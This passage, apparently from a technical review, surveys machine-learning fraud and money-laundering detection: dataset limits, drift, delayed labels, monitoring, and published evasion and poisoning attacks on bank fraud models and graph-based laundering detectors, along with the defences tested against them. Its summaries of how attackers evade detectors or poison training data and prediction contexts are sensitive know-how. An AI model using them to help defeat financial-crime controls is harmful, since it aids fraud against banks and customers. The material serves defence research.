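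Tumlin and colleagues give a probabilistic guarantee for new inputs from a whole distribution. They run the network on a calibration sample, measure how far a simpler approximation is from its outputs, and widen the predicted range accordingly. With 9,230 samples, they can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.9% of new inputs from the same distribution produce outputs within the range. The computing time depends on how long the network takes to run, so the method also works on networks too large for exact proof. On an image detector, it took about two minutes per property.

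The guarantee applies only to records "from the same distribution", so it doesn't cover drift or a fraudster who picks unusual records. The remaining 0.1% also matters more for fraud than for most uses. In a million payments, it is 1,000 payments, as many as all the frauds in the earlier example, so a guarantee over all payments could hold while failing on every fraud. A bank that wants this assurance should draw the calibration sample from confirmed frauds alone, if it has enough of them.

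## Bank fraud detection as fraud patterns and training data change

Guarantees based on a sample of past records hold only while new records resemble the old ones, and in fraud detection this resemblance rarely lasts. Customers change their habits, fraudsters abandon methods that stop working, and the bank's decisions affect which outcomes it learns.

### The Bank Account Fraud dataset

*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) released the Bank Account Fraud (BAF) suite, a public dataset for studying changes in fraud patterns and training data. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. BAF describes online applications for a bank account that comes with a credit card. A fraudster applies under a stolen or invented identity, then runs up the credit line or uses the account to receive illicit payments. The bank bears the loss because it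 cannot trace the person.

The real applications are confidential, so the researchers published synthetic ones, which they made in four steps:

1. They trained 200 LightGBM models on the real applications and chose 30 features, mostly by how much the five best models relied on them.
2. They added random noise to the real data and grouped ages and incomes into bands.
3. They trained 70 versions of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial rows and another tries to tell them from real ones.
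4. They drew 2.5 million rows from the chosen version and kept one million, so that each month's fraud rate and number of applications roughly matched the real data.

The real data run from February to September. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of each month's applications were fraudulent, with higher rates in the later months. The first six months are for training and the last two for testing. The generator cannot model time, so it treats the month as another column and loses any gradual change within a month.

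The usual measure on BAF is recall at a 5% false positive rate. *FairGBM* (2022), which uses real applications to a large European bank, explains that this cap limits how many honest applicants the bank rejects. On the original data behind BAF, the best recall was 75.4%. A model trained and tested on the anonymised synthetic data reached 56.0%, and one trained on the real data and tested on the synthetic data reached only 37.2%. BAF is useful for comparing methods, but its scores are poor estimates of the recall a bank would achieve.

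The best models on the base dataset flagged honest applicants over 50 as fraudulent at more than three times the rate of younger honest applicants.

Five variants change how fraud relates to these two age groups. Variant I shrinks the smaller group, Variant II gives one group almost five times the fraud rate of the other, and Variant III adds two columns that make fraud easier to recognise in one group. Variants IV and V also change over time. In Variant IV, the groups have fraud rates of 0.3% and 1.7% in the training months and 1.5% each in the test months. In Variant V, the two added columns help identify fraud in one group during training but not afterwards, as happens when fraudsters learn which signals exposed them.

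Jesus and colleagues trained 100 LightGBM models on each dataset. Recall was lower on Variant IV than on Variant II, and the drop from Variant III to Variant V was much larger. The best models on the base dataset were not always the best on the changing variants, so a bank that picks a model by its score on stable data may pick the wrong one. The size of the drop in Variant V is less informative, because it depends on how useful the researchers made the two columns.

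### Detection in later months

Jesus and colleagues pool the two test months, so their results cannot show a monthly trend. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at eBay come closer to measuring one in *Patching the Blind Spots*. They trained a LightGBM model on the first five months of BAF and tested it on two sets from the last three. At their loosest score cut-off, recall was 41.4% on one set and 41.2% on the other, and precision was 17.3% and 19.1%. The base dataset evidently drifts very little over that period.

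Holding the false positive rate fixed also hides changes in the analysts' work. If recall stays at 56%, precision rises from 8.8% in a month with 0.85% fraud to 14.6% in a month with 1.5% fraud, even though the model has not improved.

Real payments can change much faster. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of e-commerce fraud, the production model's precision at 80% recall fell from 61.27% in April to 19.27% in May. False alerts per fraud caught rose from 0.6 to 4.2. A lower fraud rate may explain part of the drop in precision, but it could explain all of it only if the odds that a payment was fraudulent had fallen by a factor of more than six.

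Retraining can slow such a decline. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked fraud detectors over four periods. Without retraining, F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and PR-AUC fell by 46%. Retrained versions had F1 scores 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the static one, but they also declined. The fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13% during the steepest part of the decline, too small a change to explain why PR-AUC fell by nearly half.

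It is harder to tell whether neural networks or tree-based models cope better with changes in data over time, because few public datasets allow a test. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark built from industrial data and competition datasets, identified 53 existing datasets that might contain drift but found timestamps for only 15. Its own datasets all have timestamps, so researchers can train on earlier rows and test on later ones.

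*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports how much each model's results vary on TabReD's split by time. On the three classification tasks, the standard deviation of XGBoost's AUC was at most 0.0005. TabM, one of the strongest networks in Erickson and colleagues' comparison, reached 0.0057, and another network, SNN, reached 0.0166. CatBoost, which also uses trees, reached 0.0110 on one task, so trees were not always steadier. These figures measure how repeatable a model's results are, not how well it withstands drift. Still, a bank that retrains every month should expect a network's performance to vary more from one version to the next, even if the data hardly change.

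A direct comparison on fraud data also favours trees, but the evidence is weak. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports that XGBoost's AUC fell by 0.0017 in a drift test on the IEEE-CIS payments, while the AUC of an LSTM, a network that reads records in sequence, fell by 0.0626. The test used only one dataset, and an LSTM is an unusual choice for tabular data. Time order also did not significantly handicap the foundation models in *Beyond IID*. Trees' consistency between versions is a better reason for a bank to choose them than their resistance to drift, which is unproven.

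### Labels that arrive late or never

All these tests use data whose outcomes are already known, but a working bank has to wait to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. *ARMS* (2020), a system for managing fraud rules, counts a payment as fraud only after an analyst confirms the fraud or after a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes the payment and gets the money back. It does not count declined payments, because nobody knows how they would have turned out.

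Late fraud reports make a model's recent performance look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 frauds occur in September and the model catches 800, which the bank confirms by phone within days. The bank learns of the other 200 only when customers read their statements and report them. If customers have reported half of them by the end of October, measured recall for September is 800/900, or 89%, although true recall is 80%.

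Suppose true recall falls from 80% in September to 60% in October. By the end of November, the bank knows of the 600 October frauds it caught and 200 of the 400 it missed, so October's recall appears to be 75%. September's figure has settled at 80% by then, so the 20-point drop looks like five points. Comparing the two months after the same waiting time gives 89% and 75%, a drop of 14 points, which is closer to the true 20.

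Blocked payments cause a more lasting bias. In the example from the first section, the model flags 5,795 of a million payments, and 800 of the flagged payments are frauds. If the bank blocks all of them without contacting the customers, it never learns which 800 were frauds. Counting every blocked payment as fraud gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 5,795/5,995, or 97%, but the true figures are 13.8% and 80%. Excluding the blocked payments is no better, because only payments that scored below the threshold remain, so the measured recall is zero.

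The approved payments are also a poor basis for retraining. They contain 200 frauds among 994,205 rows, which is about a fifth of the true fraud rate, and those 200 are the frauds the old model scored as least suspicious. A new model trained only on these rows would see no examples of the 800 blocked frauds and could approve similar payments.

Approving a small random share of the payments the model would block gives the bank an unbiased sample of them. If it approves 1%, it lets through about 58 payments, of which about eight are frauds. Each stands for 100, which gives the correct estimate of 800 frauds caught. But chance could easily make the count five or eleven, so the estimate could range from 500 to 1,100. For a more precise estimate, the bank needs several months of data or a larger share, and every fraud it lets through costs money.

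BAF's labels cover almost everyone who applied, because the bank rejected few applicants before recording outcomes. Those it did reject were mainly turned down for legal reasons or because they were not eligible for the card. The labels are therefore more complete than those most banks collect once a model is making decisions.

### A warning that needs no labels

Because outcomes arrive late, banks also watch the model's scores, which are available at once. The population stability index compares the share of cases in each score band today with the share in a reference period:

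PSI = sum over bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | 0.003 |
| Middle | 8% | 11% | 0.010 |
| High | 2% | 4% | 0.014 |

The total before rounding is 0.026, well below the usual alarm threshold of 0.1, even though the high band has doubled. If every payment in that band raises an alert, a bank with a million payments now has 40,000 alerts instead of 20,000. The formula multiplies each band's relative change by the change in its share, so even a large relative change in a small band adds little to the total. If the other two bands shrank in proportion, the high band would have to grow to about 8.6% of payments, more than four times its normal size, before the index reached 0.1.

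The index barely changes when fraudsters successfully evade the model. Suppose all 800 frauds that the model used to catch now resemble ordinary payments and move from the high band to the low one. Recall falls from 80% to zero, but the high band shrinks only from 2% to 1.92%, and the index is about 0.00003. The index can also trigger an alarm when nothing is wrong with the model, for instance because customers shop differently before Christmas.

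A bank can track the size of the high band separately and examine its payments more closely. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) measured how the reasons for a model's scores changed over time on the simulated Sparkov payments. The relative importance of the features shifted more than three times as much for frauds as for all payments together. A bank can measure the shift for frauds only once it has their labels. The study suggests using the payments with the top 1% of scores, which the bank can identify immediately, although changing the model also changes which payments are in that group.

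### Retraining on approved payments

At eBay, Qu and colleagues tested what happens when the training data contain only approved transactions, because rules and a screening model have already removed the rest. They evaluated on a small group of transactions that the company had approved regardless of score. They updated a tree-based detector in several ways and compared each version with the unchanged model, reporting the differences in percentage points.

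| Update | Recall at equal precision | Precision at equal recall |
|---|---|---|
| One cautious extra round of training | −7.69 | −2.85 |
| 100 extra rounds | −46.39 | −34.80 |
| Full retraining with the newer data | −46.39 | −41.73 |
| Model unchanged, extra rules on top | +2.26 | +1.60 |

The two figures of −46.39 mean that the updated models never reached the old model's precision, so their recall counts as zero. For the last row, the researchers gave three language models summaries of the detector's weaknesses and had them generate readable rules, such as combined thresholds on several columns. The researchers kept the rules that newer data supported and used them to adjust the scores. They can switch the rules off without changing the detector.

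Qu and colleagues attribute the failures to selection bias. That plausibly explains the cautious update's failure, but full retraining adds newer data to the old, which should not degrade a model as badly as it did here. Their validation month also came from the unbiased group. If they used that month for the updates, the small sample could have caused some of the degradation. On BAF, where selection is slight, full retraining raised precision at equal recall by 0.08 to 0.71 points, although it lowered recall somewhat at equal precision.

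eBay's researchers measured the gains from the rules on the company's private data. In a replay of seven months of traffic, rules fitted on one month raised an older production model's precision by an average of 5.64 points at equal recall. eBay had not deployed the rules, and the researchers did not compare them with rules from an ordinary rule-mining program. The more useful lesson for a bank is to test a retrained model on payments approved regardless of score before replacing the old one.

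### Evasion attacks on real bank data

Retraining also gives an attacker a way to influence the model. Researchers at Politecnico di Milano studied this in two steps, starting with attacks that evade a fixed model. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) used two datasets of real, legitimate online transfers from one banking group, about a million in all. The researchers added synthetic frauds, about 1% of the total, with the help of the bank's experts.

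The hypothetical attacker already controls a customer's account and can choose only the amount and time of each transfer. The detector's inputs are mostly aggregates, such as the customer's total spending over the past month. Unlike CAPGD, the attacker cannot set these inputs directly, and instead tests candidate transfers on the oracle, an imitation of the bank's model.

In the first of three scenarios, the attacker tries to take €50,000 from each of 80 customers in 20 transfers. The black-box attacker trains the oracle on an older dataset. The grey-box attacker also knows how the bank computes its features, and the white-box attacker has a perfect copy of the detector.

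| Detector | Frauds missed, black-box | Money stolen, black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63% | €0.65m | €0.70m | €1.58m |
| Neural network | 85% | €1.59m | €1.69m | €2.53m |
| XGBoost | 80% | €1.27m | €1.41m | €2.38m |
| Logistic regression | 100% | €2.33m | €2.26m | €3.99m |
| Active learning | 54% | €0.34m | €0.50m | €1.20m |
| Banksealer | 95% | €2.14m | – | €3.89m |

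The active learning system combines a network that detects anomalies with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback. The bank itself used Banksealer. The neural network with two hidden layers did worse than both the random forest and XGBoost. Knowing the features barely helped the attacker, but having a perfect copy of the model removed all risk of detection.

The sums are probably too high for a bank that reacts quickly, because they include every missed fraud, even those after the bank has caught another one on the same account. When the bank used the random forest to detect fraud, it noticed the attack on 93% of the customers, and freezing their accounts at that point would have prevented later losses. Carminati and colleagues also caution that they did not compare the cost of false alerts. The detectors were trained on synthetic frauds, so real detectors might do better or worse.

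### Poisoning through retraining

Three years later, the Milan group simulated attacks on a bank that retrains its fraud model. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, the attacker's undetected frauds enter the training data labelled as legitimate payments, so the attacker does not need to edit any labels. Each retraining shifts the model's decision boundary slightly, which lets the attacker take larger sums.

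An attacker with full knowledge went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million from 30 customers. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attack in 55% to 91% of cases, but the attacks lasted up to a couple of months and the average loss ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. The attack depends on customers being slow to report fraud, because a customer who disputes the first transfer corrects its label and alerts the bank.

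The defence resembles adversarial training. The bank alters some of its own harmless payments to imitate stealthy frauds, finds the ones its model misses, and adds them to the training data with the label "fraud". Against attackers without full knowledge, this sometimes stopped every fraud and otherwise reduced the average loss by 32% to 96%. Against attackers with full knowledge, it reduced the average loss by 18% to 84%. The active-learning detector benefited less and sometimes got worse. A standard filter for unusual training rows achieved little, because attackers design the poisoned payments to look normal.

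False positives rose by 13% to 83%. The bank with 4,995 false alerts per million payments would then have about 5,700 to 9,100. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how often such attacks occur, which cannot be determined from a simulation.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) questions whether poisoning is practical, because fraudsters could hardly inject enough payments to affect a model trained on a production system's huge daily volume. This objection is strongest for large banks. The newer dataset in the 2020 study had only 470,801 transfers over five months, and a few fraudsters have more influence on data of that size. But the Milan attacker only needs the model to make mistakes on a few customers, which should take far fewer payments than lowering its overall accuracy. Some of the effect may not require retraining, since each accepted fraud raises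 the customer's average spending and makes the next one look more normal.

### Later work and the move to live contexts

Later, *FRAUDability* (2023) used simulated attacks to estimate which customers are most exposed to fraud. Zeng and colleagues, whose FraudBench compares test protocols, also mention attackers trained by reinforcement learning. They find that studies differ too much in their datasets, models and measures to give a clear picture.

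Tabular foundation models can be poisoned at prediction time because they use labelled rows as context for each prediction. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) added a copy of the row being predicted to the context, with the wrong label. Across 30 datasets, one such copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the right label had almost no effect, so the wrong label caused the reversals. Performance on other rows hardly changed.

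When Alparslan trained older models on the same poisoned rows, a random forest almost always gave the wrong answer, CatBoost did so as often as the foundation models, and logistic regression rarely did. A poisoned row in a foundation model's live context works immediately, whereas an older model must first be trained on it. The attacker can delete the row afterwards, leaving nothing for an investigator to find unless the bank records the context behind each prediction.

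The contexts had at most 2,400 rows, and the attacker could write to the source of the labelled data, which an ordinary fraudster cannot. But a bank could accidentally give outsiders some of that power if its context includes recent payments marked as harmless only because nobody has disputed them yet. Waiting until the dispute period ends would prevent this but leave the model with older examples, which makes drift worse. Alparslan recommends controlling who can change the source, recording which rows each prediction used, and checking the context before predicting. A search for duplicates would catch these exact copies, but it might miss a less obvious attack.

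### What payment companies have published

Payment companies have meanwhile built foundation models of their own. These differ from TabPFN and TabICL in that they learn from the companies' real transactions, often as sequences of purchases. The published gains are all company claims:

- *TREASURE* (2025), from Visa, claims to outperform the company's deployed system for detecting abnormal behaviour by 111%.
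- *TransactionGPT* (2025), trained on data from one of the world's largest payment networks, claims a 22% relative improvement over the production model on a "business-critical" anomaly measure.
- *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from Ant International, claims that adapting an existing model to a new business improved a business measure by 34.5% over training the same design from scratch.

None of these figures measures robustness to attack or drift. They are also hard to interpret, because a relative gain of 111% could mean that recall rose from 10% to 21% or from 40% to 84%, with very different consequences for customers. The Ant International result is somewhat relevant to drift, since a new business's data differs greatly from the existing data and usually has few labels. But the comparison is only with the same design trained from scratch, so we don't know whether boosted trees would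 have adapted just as well.

*TREASURE* leaves drift to future work and proposes handling it with in-context learning. The model could then use recent labelled payments to adapt to new fraud patterns without retraining. However, it would also depend on those labels being correct when it makes each decision, the weakness that Alparslan exploited.

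## Money-laundering detection when payments are rerouted

Most fraud is eventually labeled, because cardholders dispute payments they did not make. Laundering payments go undisputed, because the same people usually control both the sending and the receiving account. Each payment also tends to look ordinary, so a model that scores one payment at a time will miss the pattern across several payments that reveals laundering.

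Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, give an example of eight payments, three of which form a loop:

| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2019 | Account A, bank 1 | Account C, bank 1 | 1,400 USD |
| 1 June 2019 | Account C, bank 1 | Account D, bank 3 | 1,200 CHF |
| 7 July 2019 | Account D, bank 3 | Account A, bank 1 | 1,100 USD |

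Any of these rows could be a payment to a supplier, but together the payments return most of A's money to A through two other accounts, which is a strong sign of laundering. Bank 3 cannot see the loop because it does not handle the first payment.

### From a table to a graph

Researchers therefore turn the payment table into a graph, in which each account is a node and each payment is an edge, or arrow, from sender to receiver. Known laundering schemes have recognisable shapes in this graph. In a fan-out, one account pays many others. In a scatter-gather pattern, one account pays several intermediaries, who all pay the same final account. These shapes do not prove laundering, since an employer who pays wages also produces a fan-out.

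A graph neural network takes this structure as input and starts with a list of numbers for every account. In each round, it computes a message for every payment from the sender's numbers and the payment's features, such as amount and date. It then updates each account's numbers by combining them with the messages from incoming payments. After two rounds, an account's numbers reflect payments up to two steps away. Networks built for payments also send messages backwards, from receiver to sender, so that an account's numbers also reflect where its money went. A final layer scores each payment from its features and the numbers of the two accounts it connects.

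Boosted trees can use the graph too, if a separate program first computes features such as the number of loops around an account. Altman and colleagues compared both approaches on payments from AMLworld, their simulator of a financial system with criminals in it. The HI datasets have a higher share of laundering than the LI datasets. The figures are F1 scores, in per cent.

| Model | HI-Small | LI-Small | HI-Medium | LI-Medium |
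|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, a basic graph network | 28.7 | 7.9 | 42.3 | 3.9 |
| GIN that also updates payment features | 47.7 | 20.6 | 49.3 | 6.2 |
| PNA, a graph network | 56.8 | 16.5 | 59.7 | 27.7 |
| LightGBM with graph features | 62.9 | 20.8 | 59.5 | 20.9 |
| XGBoost with graph features | 63.2 | 27.3 | 65.7 | 28.2 |

PNA combines messages using their mean, minimum, maximum and spread, while GIN only sums them. XGBoost performed best on all four datasets, although PNA came close on LI-Medium without hand-designed features. A bank that already runs boosted trees would probably find it easier to start by adding graph features.

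### A column for every payment

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests how graph networks perform when launderers reroute payments. Earlier attacks on graph networks altered the adjacency matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every account, in which a 1 means that the row's account pays the column's account. The matrix has only one entry for each such pair, however many payments they exchange. A multigraph records each payment separately. In the study's laundering datasets, more than half of the connected pairs have several payments, and these pairs account for over 91% of all payments.

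Suppose A pays B €900 and later €850, and B then pays C €1,700. There is also a fourth account, D. In an adjacency matrix, both payments from A to B merge into one entry, so an attack can alter the link only as a whole. An incidence matrix has one column per payment, with −1 for the sender and +1 for the receiver:

| Account | Payment 1 (€900) | Payment 2 (€850) | Payment 3 (€1,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
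| A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To reroute payment 2 to D, the attack moves the +1 in that payment's column from B's row to D's and leaves payment 1 unchanged. Heijmans and colleagues rewrote the calculations of multigraph versions of GIN and PNA in terms of this matrix, which let them compute how changing any single payment affects the predictions.

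### Searching for the most damaging routes

The attacker can change the receivers of at most Δ payments, where Δ is the attack budget. The attacker cannot add or remove payments, or change their senders, amounts or dates. This is an evasion attack because the model is already trained.

A payment goes either to one account or to another, which leaves a gradient attack no small step to take. The Delft attack replaces the choice with probabilities. For payment j, p(j) is the probability of rerouting it, and Q(j, i) is the probability that account i is then the new receiver. The column for payment j becomes:

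- −1 for the sender
- 1 − p(j) for the original receiver
- p(j) × Q(j, i) for any other account i

If payment 2 has a 0.4 probability of rerouting, and the new receiver is C with probability 0.75 or D with probability 0.25, its column is −1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1. For simplicity, let each message be the amount in thousands of euros. B then collects 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.41 instead of 1.75, and its total falls by another 0.085 for every further 0.1 of rerouting probability. The attack uses slopes like this, computed through the whole network, to find which probabilities to raise.

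The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of rerouted payments, and it must not exceed the budget Δ. If a step pushes the sum over Δ, the projection replaces the probabilities with the nearest set that fits. For example, four payments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 have a sum of 2.6. If the budget is 2, the projection subtracts 0.15 from each, which leaves 0.75, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.15. At the end, the attack uses the probabilities to sample routes. In the laundering tests, it sampled 50 versions and kept the one with the lowest PR-AUC.

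The full method needs a number for every combination of payment and possible receiver. The smaller HI dataset has 5.1 million payments and 515,088 accounts, which makes about 2.6 trillion combinations. Heijmans and colleagues therefore adapted a block-wise method that Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues developed for ordinary graphs in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021). The method optimises one random block of payments and candidate receivers at a time. Once at least half of the payments in the block have a rerouting probability above zero, it keeps the half with the highest probabilities and replaces the rest. Memory use then depends on the size of the block rather than the size of the bank.

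An attack that visibly changes the graph would be easy to notice, so the researchers added an optional penalty for changing the number of short loops. These are 2-cycles, in which two accounts pay each other, and 3-cycles such as the one from A through C and D:

penalty = 1/(2n) × sum over c = 2, 3 of [ (Tr(S^c) − Tr(S′^c)) / c ]²

Here n is the number of accounts, and S and S′ are the adjacency matrices before and after the attack, with repeated payments counted roughly once. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For S³, this sum is the number of ways to leave an account and return to it in three steps. A loop of three accounts is counted three times, once from each starting point, so the formula divides by c. The method only counts loops of up to three accounts because longer routes can revisit accounts, and the formula would count those routes as loops.

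A weight λ balances the penalty against damage to the model. At λ = 0.05, the loop counts changed far less than without the penalty, while the model's PR-AUC under attack rose by less than one point. Higher weights mainly weakened the attack. The penalty covers only the totals for the whole graph, so a bank that monitors other statistics, or loops around particular accounts, might still notice the change.

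### A test on artificial patterns

Heijmans and colleagues first used random graphs of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The network had to identify which of 11 patterns each account belonged to, such as fan-ins and loops of up to six payments. Average PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80% when the attack rerouted 10% of the payments. They then used adversarial training, generating new rerouted graphs at every training step. This kept average PR-AUC at about 88% under the same attack and near 99% on unaltered graphs. Training against an attack that rerouted only 0.5% of payments gave most of this benefit.

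These figures probably overstate the harm. The attack compares predictions on the altered graph with the original labels, and the description of this test does not mention recomputing the labels. Rerouting one payment can break a loop of six, and a network that then correctly reports no loop would be marked wrong under the old label. Detection of loops of five and six payments fell the most, from near perfect to below 60%, which fits this explanation.

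### When launderers can reroute only their own payments

The tests on AMLworld avoid that difficulty, because an illicit payment is still illicit when it goes to a different criminal account. Heijmans and colleagues used HI-Small, where 0.102% of payments are laundering, and LI-Small, where 0.051% are. They split the payments by date and tested on the latest 17%. They used the multigraph GIN with two rounds of message passing to classify each payment.

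In the criminal threat model, the attacker can reroute only illicit payments, and only to criminal accounts, meaning accounts that send or receive at least one illicit payment. The HI-Small test period has 1,611 illicit payments and 6,357 criminal accounts, few enough for the whole problem to fit into one block. The baseline is random rerouting under the same rules, which also uses the best of 50 draws.

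When the attack rerouted half of the illicit payments, its largest budget, it lowered PR-AUC by up to a fifth in relative terms, for example from 0.50 to 0.40. Rerouting up to 5% of the illicit payments, about 80 on HI-Small, lowered PR-AUC by less than 5%. Random rerouting lowered PR-AUC much less than the attack did, so the choice of payments and receivers matters more than the disruption itself. These results suggest that a launderer would have to reorganise a large part of the operation to weaken detection substantially.

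Adversarial training removed most of the damage. After fine-tuning against attacks on 20% of the illicit payments, the network lost only about as much to attacks at a 50% budget as the undefended network lost to random rerouting. Fine-tuning against attacks on 10% helped less on HI-Small. PR-AUC on unaltered payments rose slightly with the 20% training and fell slightly with the 10% training, by at most 1.3 percentage points either way.

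The spread around these results comes from only three runs of the attack on one trained model per dataset, so it doesn't include the variation between training runs, which can be large for graph networks. In the AMLworld comparison, the F1 of the GIN with updated payment features had a standard deviation of 7.9 points on HI-Small. A change of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance, and so could some of the difference between the defended and undefended models.

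At a 50% budget, the multigraph PNA lost about 3% of its PR-AUC on HI-Small, barely more than the 2% it lost to random rerouting, but about 24% on LI-Small. A bank therefore could not tell which network is more robust by testing on one dataset. Heijmans and colleagues did not attack the XGBoost model that uses graph features, which was the most accurate model in the earlier comparison. Its loop counts also change when payments are rerouted, so it may have the same weakness.

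### Results without the restriction

The Delft group also ran an unconstrained version, in which the attacker can send any payment, including those of honest customers, to any account. Its results measure something different from those of the constrained version.

| | Criminal threat model | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the attacker can reroute | Illicit ones | All |
| Possible new receivers | Criminal accounts | All accounts |
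| Datasets | 2 small | 2 small, 2 medium |
| Largest budget | 50% of illicit payments | 10% of all payments |
| Relative loss of PR-AUC, GIN | Up to 20% | 39% to 70% |
| Effect of adversarial training on clean PR-AUC | At most 1.3 points either way | Loss of 2.0 to 6.5 points |

The budgets differ greatly in size. On HI-Small, half of the illicit test payments is about 800 payments, while a tenth of all test payments is about 86,000. As the researchers point out, no launderer could redirect 86,000 payments between strangers.

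In the unconstrained version, random rerouting alone cut PR-AUC by 19% to 64%, and on the medium datasets the reduction was within six percentage points of the attack's. These results are more relevant to a bank with badly corrupted receiver data than to one facing clever criminals. On HI-Small and LI-Medium, the adversarially trained network did worse than the undefended one until the attack rerouted more than 2% of all payments. A bank that trained against the unconstrained attack would therefore detect laundering less well in everyday use, in exchange for protection it is unlikely to need.

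### How much the attacker has to know

In all these tests, the attacker knows the network's weights, the complete graph of payments and which payments are illicit. A launderer knows only a few accounts and does not know about the millions of other payments that affect the scores. The criminal threat model also treats all launderers in the data as one attacker with thousands of accounts, when most would have a handful and would not know the other launderers.

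Some of those accounts may not be under criminal control. AMLworld marks money as illicit from its source onwards, so if a crime boss pays an employee with drug money, that payment counts as laundering. The employee's account is then criminal under the Delft definition, and the attack can send other launderers' money there.

Rerouting can also leave an account paying out more money than it has. If A's payment of €850 goes to D instead of B, B has received only €900 but still pays C €1,700. The attack doesn't check balances, so it could produce this result even if B had no other money, much as the careless attacks on loan records changed the loan amount without changing the instalment. A realistic attack would also have to reroute the later payments, which would use more of the budget.

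All this suggests that real launderers would do less damage than the tests show. However, the tests leave out other tactics that could increase the damage, such as changing amounts and dates, opening new accounts or splitting payments. A better search could also find more damaging attacks, so the full-knowledge setting may not be the upper bound on vulnerability that Heijmans and colleagues describe.

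Evasion may not require knowledge of the particular model either. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a new laundering benchmark, used a program to alter the laundering schemes in AMLworld by inserting intermediaries, merging or splitting accounts, and adjusting amounts and times. The program learned to make edits that lowered the score a detector gave the schemes. When that detector was a boosted-tree model, the average precision (a measure close to PR-AUC) of a different kind of model, a multigraph GIN, still fell by a third, from 0.638 to 0.430. The allowed edits were much broader than in the Delft study, so the two losses aren't directly comparable. The detectors also seem to have been retrained on the altered data, in which case the schemes were harder to learn and not merely new to the model.

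The defence has been tested against only one attack, the Delft group's own, which the networks had also trained against. The group reran the attack on the defended networks, which is a fairer test than reusing old altered graphs. But in the loan experiments, defences trained on one attack often failed against a stronger one. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) tested seven popular defences with attacks designed specifically against each, and most were hardly better than no defence.

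### Perfect labels and the labels banks have

AMLworld simulates people, companies and banks that pay salaries, buy supplies and move savings. Some of them earn money from one of nine crimes, such as smuggling or extortion. The simulator tracks that money from account to account, so it can label every laundering payment. Altman and colleagues see this as an advantage over real data, in which most laundering goes undetected. Complete labels do help when comparing two models, because neither is marked wrong for flagging laundering that investigators missed.

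A realism check compared one large simulated dataset with published results from an Italian bank. Laundering payments in two related patterns made up about one in 21,440 payments in the simulation and one in 21,000 at the bank. The rates are close, but the bank's figure counts only payments found by searching for those two patterns, so it gives little information about laundering that went undetected.

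In *AMLGENTEX*, Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, describe the errors in the labels banks work with. These labels come mostly from suspicious activity reports, which record an analyst's suspicion, not a confirmed crime. Courts rarely tell the bank how a case ended. Analysts who face many false alerts may report a customer to be safe, and may suspect others only because they dealt with that customer. The group's simulator, AMLgentex, can remove or falsify labels to imitate each of these errors.

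Its public dataset has 100,000 accounts at 12 simulated banks, of which 1,850 launder money. Some schemes span up to seven banks. The researchers chose the laundering settings so that about 98% of a decision tree's alerts would be false, the top of the range reported for rule-based systems. (The AML literature often calls this share the false positive rate, a term that usually means something else.) Scores on this dataset are therefore low partly by design, and only the differences between conditions are informative.

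Every model got worse as labels became scarcer. Two graph networks, GCN and GraphSAGE, scored highest overall but also depended most on labels, while the other models gained only modestly from extra ones. A bank with few confirmed cases can therefore expect a smaller advantage from graph networks than published comparisons show.

Missing labels would also weaken the Delft defence, which generates training examples by rerouting illicit payments between accounts already labelled as criminal. If a bank has identified a fifth of its launderers, it can reroute only their payments, and the other launderers stay in the training data as examples of honest behaviour. The bank also can't measure how well its model resists launderers it has never identified. Neither study tested the defence with missing labels.

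Banks also lack most of the payment graph. Altman and colleagues compared banks that pooled nothing, banks that trained a shared model on private graphs, and banks that shared both the model and the graph. Results generally improved with each step, and most with the shared graph. The Delft tests pool the payments of all banks, so they test both detection and attack on a graph that no real bank has. Östman and colleagues tried federated learning, in which banks exchange model weights but keep their data. Performance rose slightly as more banks joined, but stayed well below that of a model with all the banks' data. That model reached an average precision of about 0.15 at recalls above 60%, even with only 60% of the labels.

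AMLgentex also includes a form of drift. Its simulated launderers use fan-ins, fan-outs and a third simple pattern for eight weeks, then switch to more complex ones. Performance fell as the test period moved into the new behaviour, recovered around the halfway point, and then fell again. It recovered because the new patterns begin with a fan-in or fan-out, which the models had already learned to detect. A bank checking its results then might conclude that the problem had passed. However, the launderers change patterns on a fixed date and do not react to being caught.

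### Patterns that follow no template

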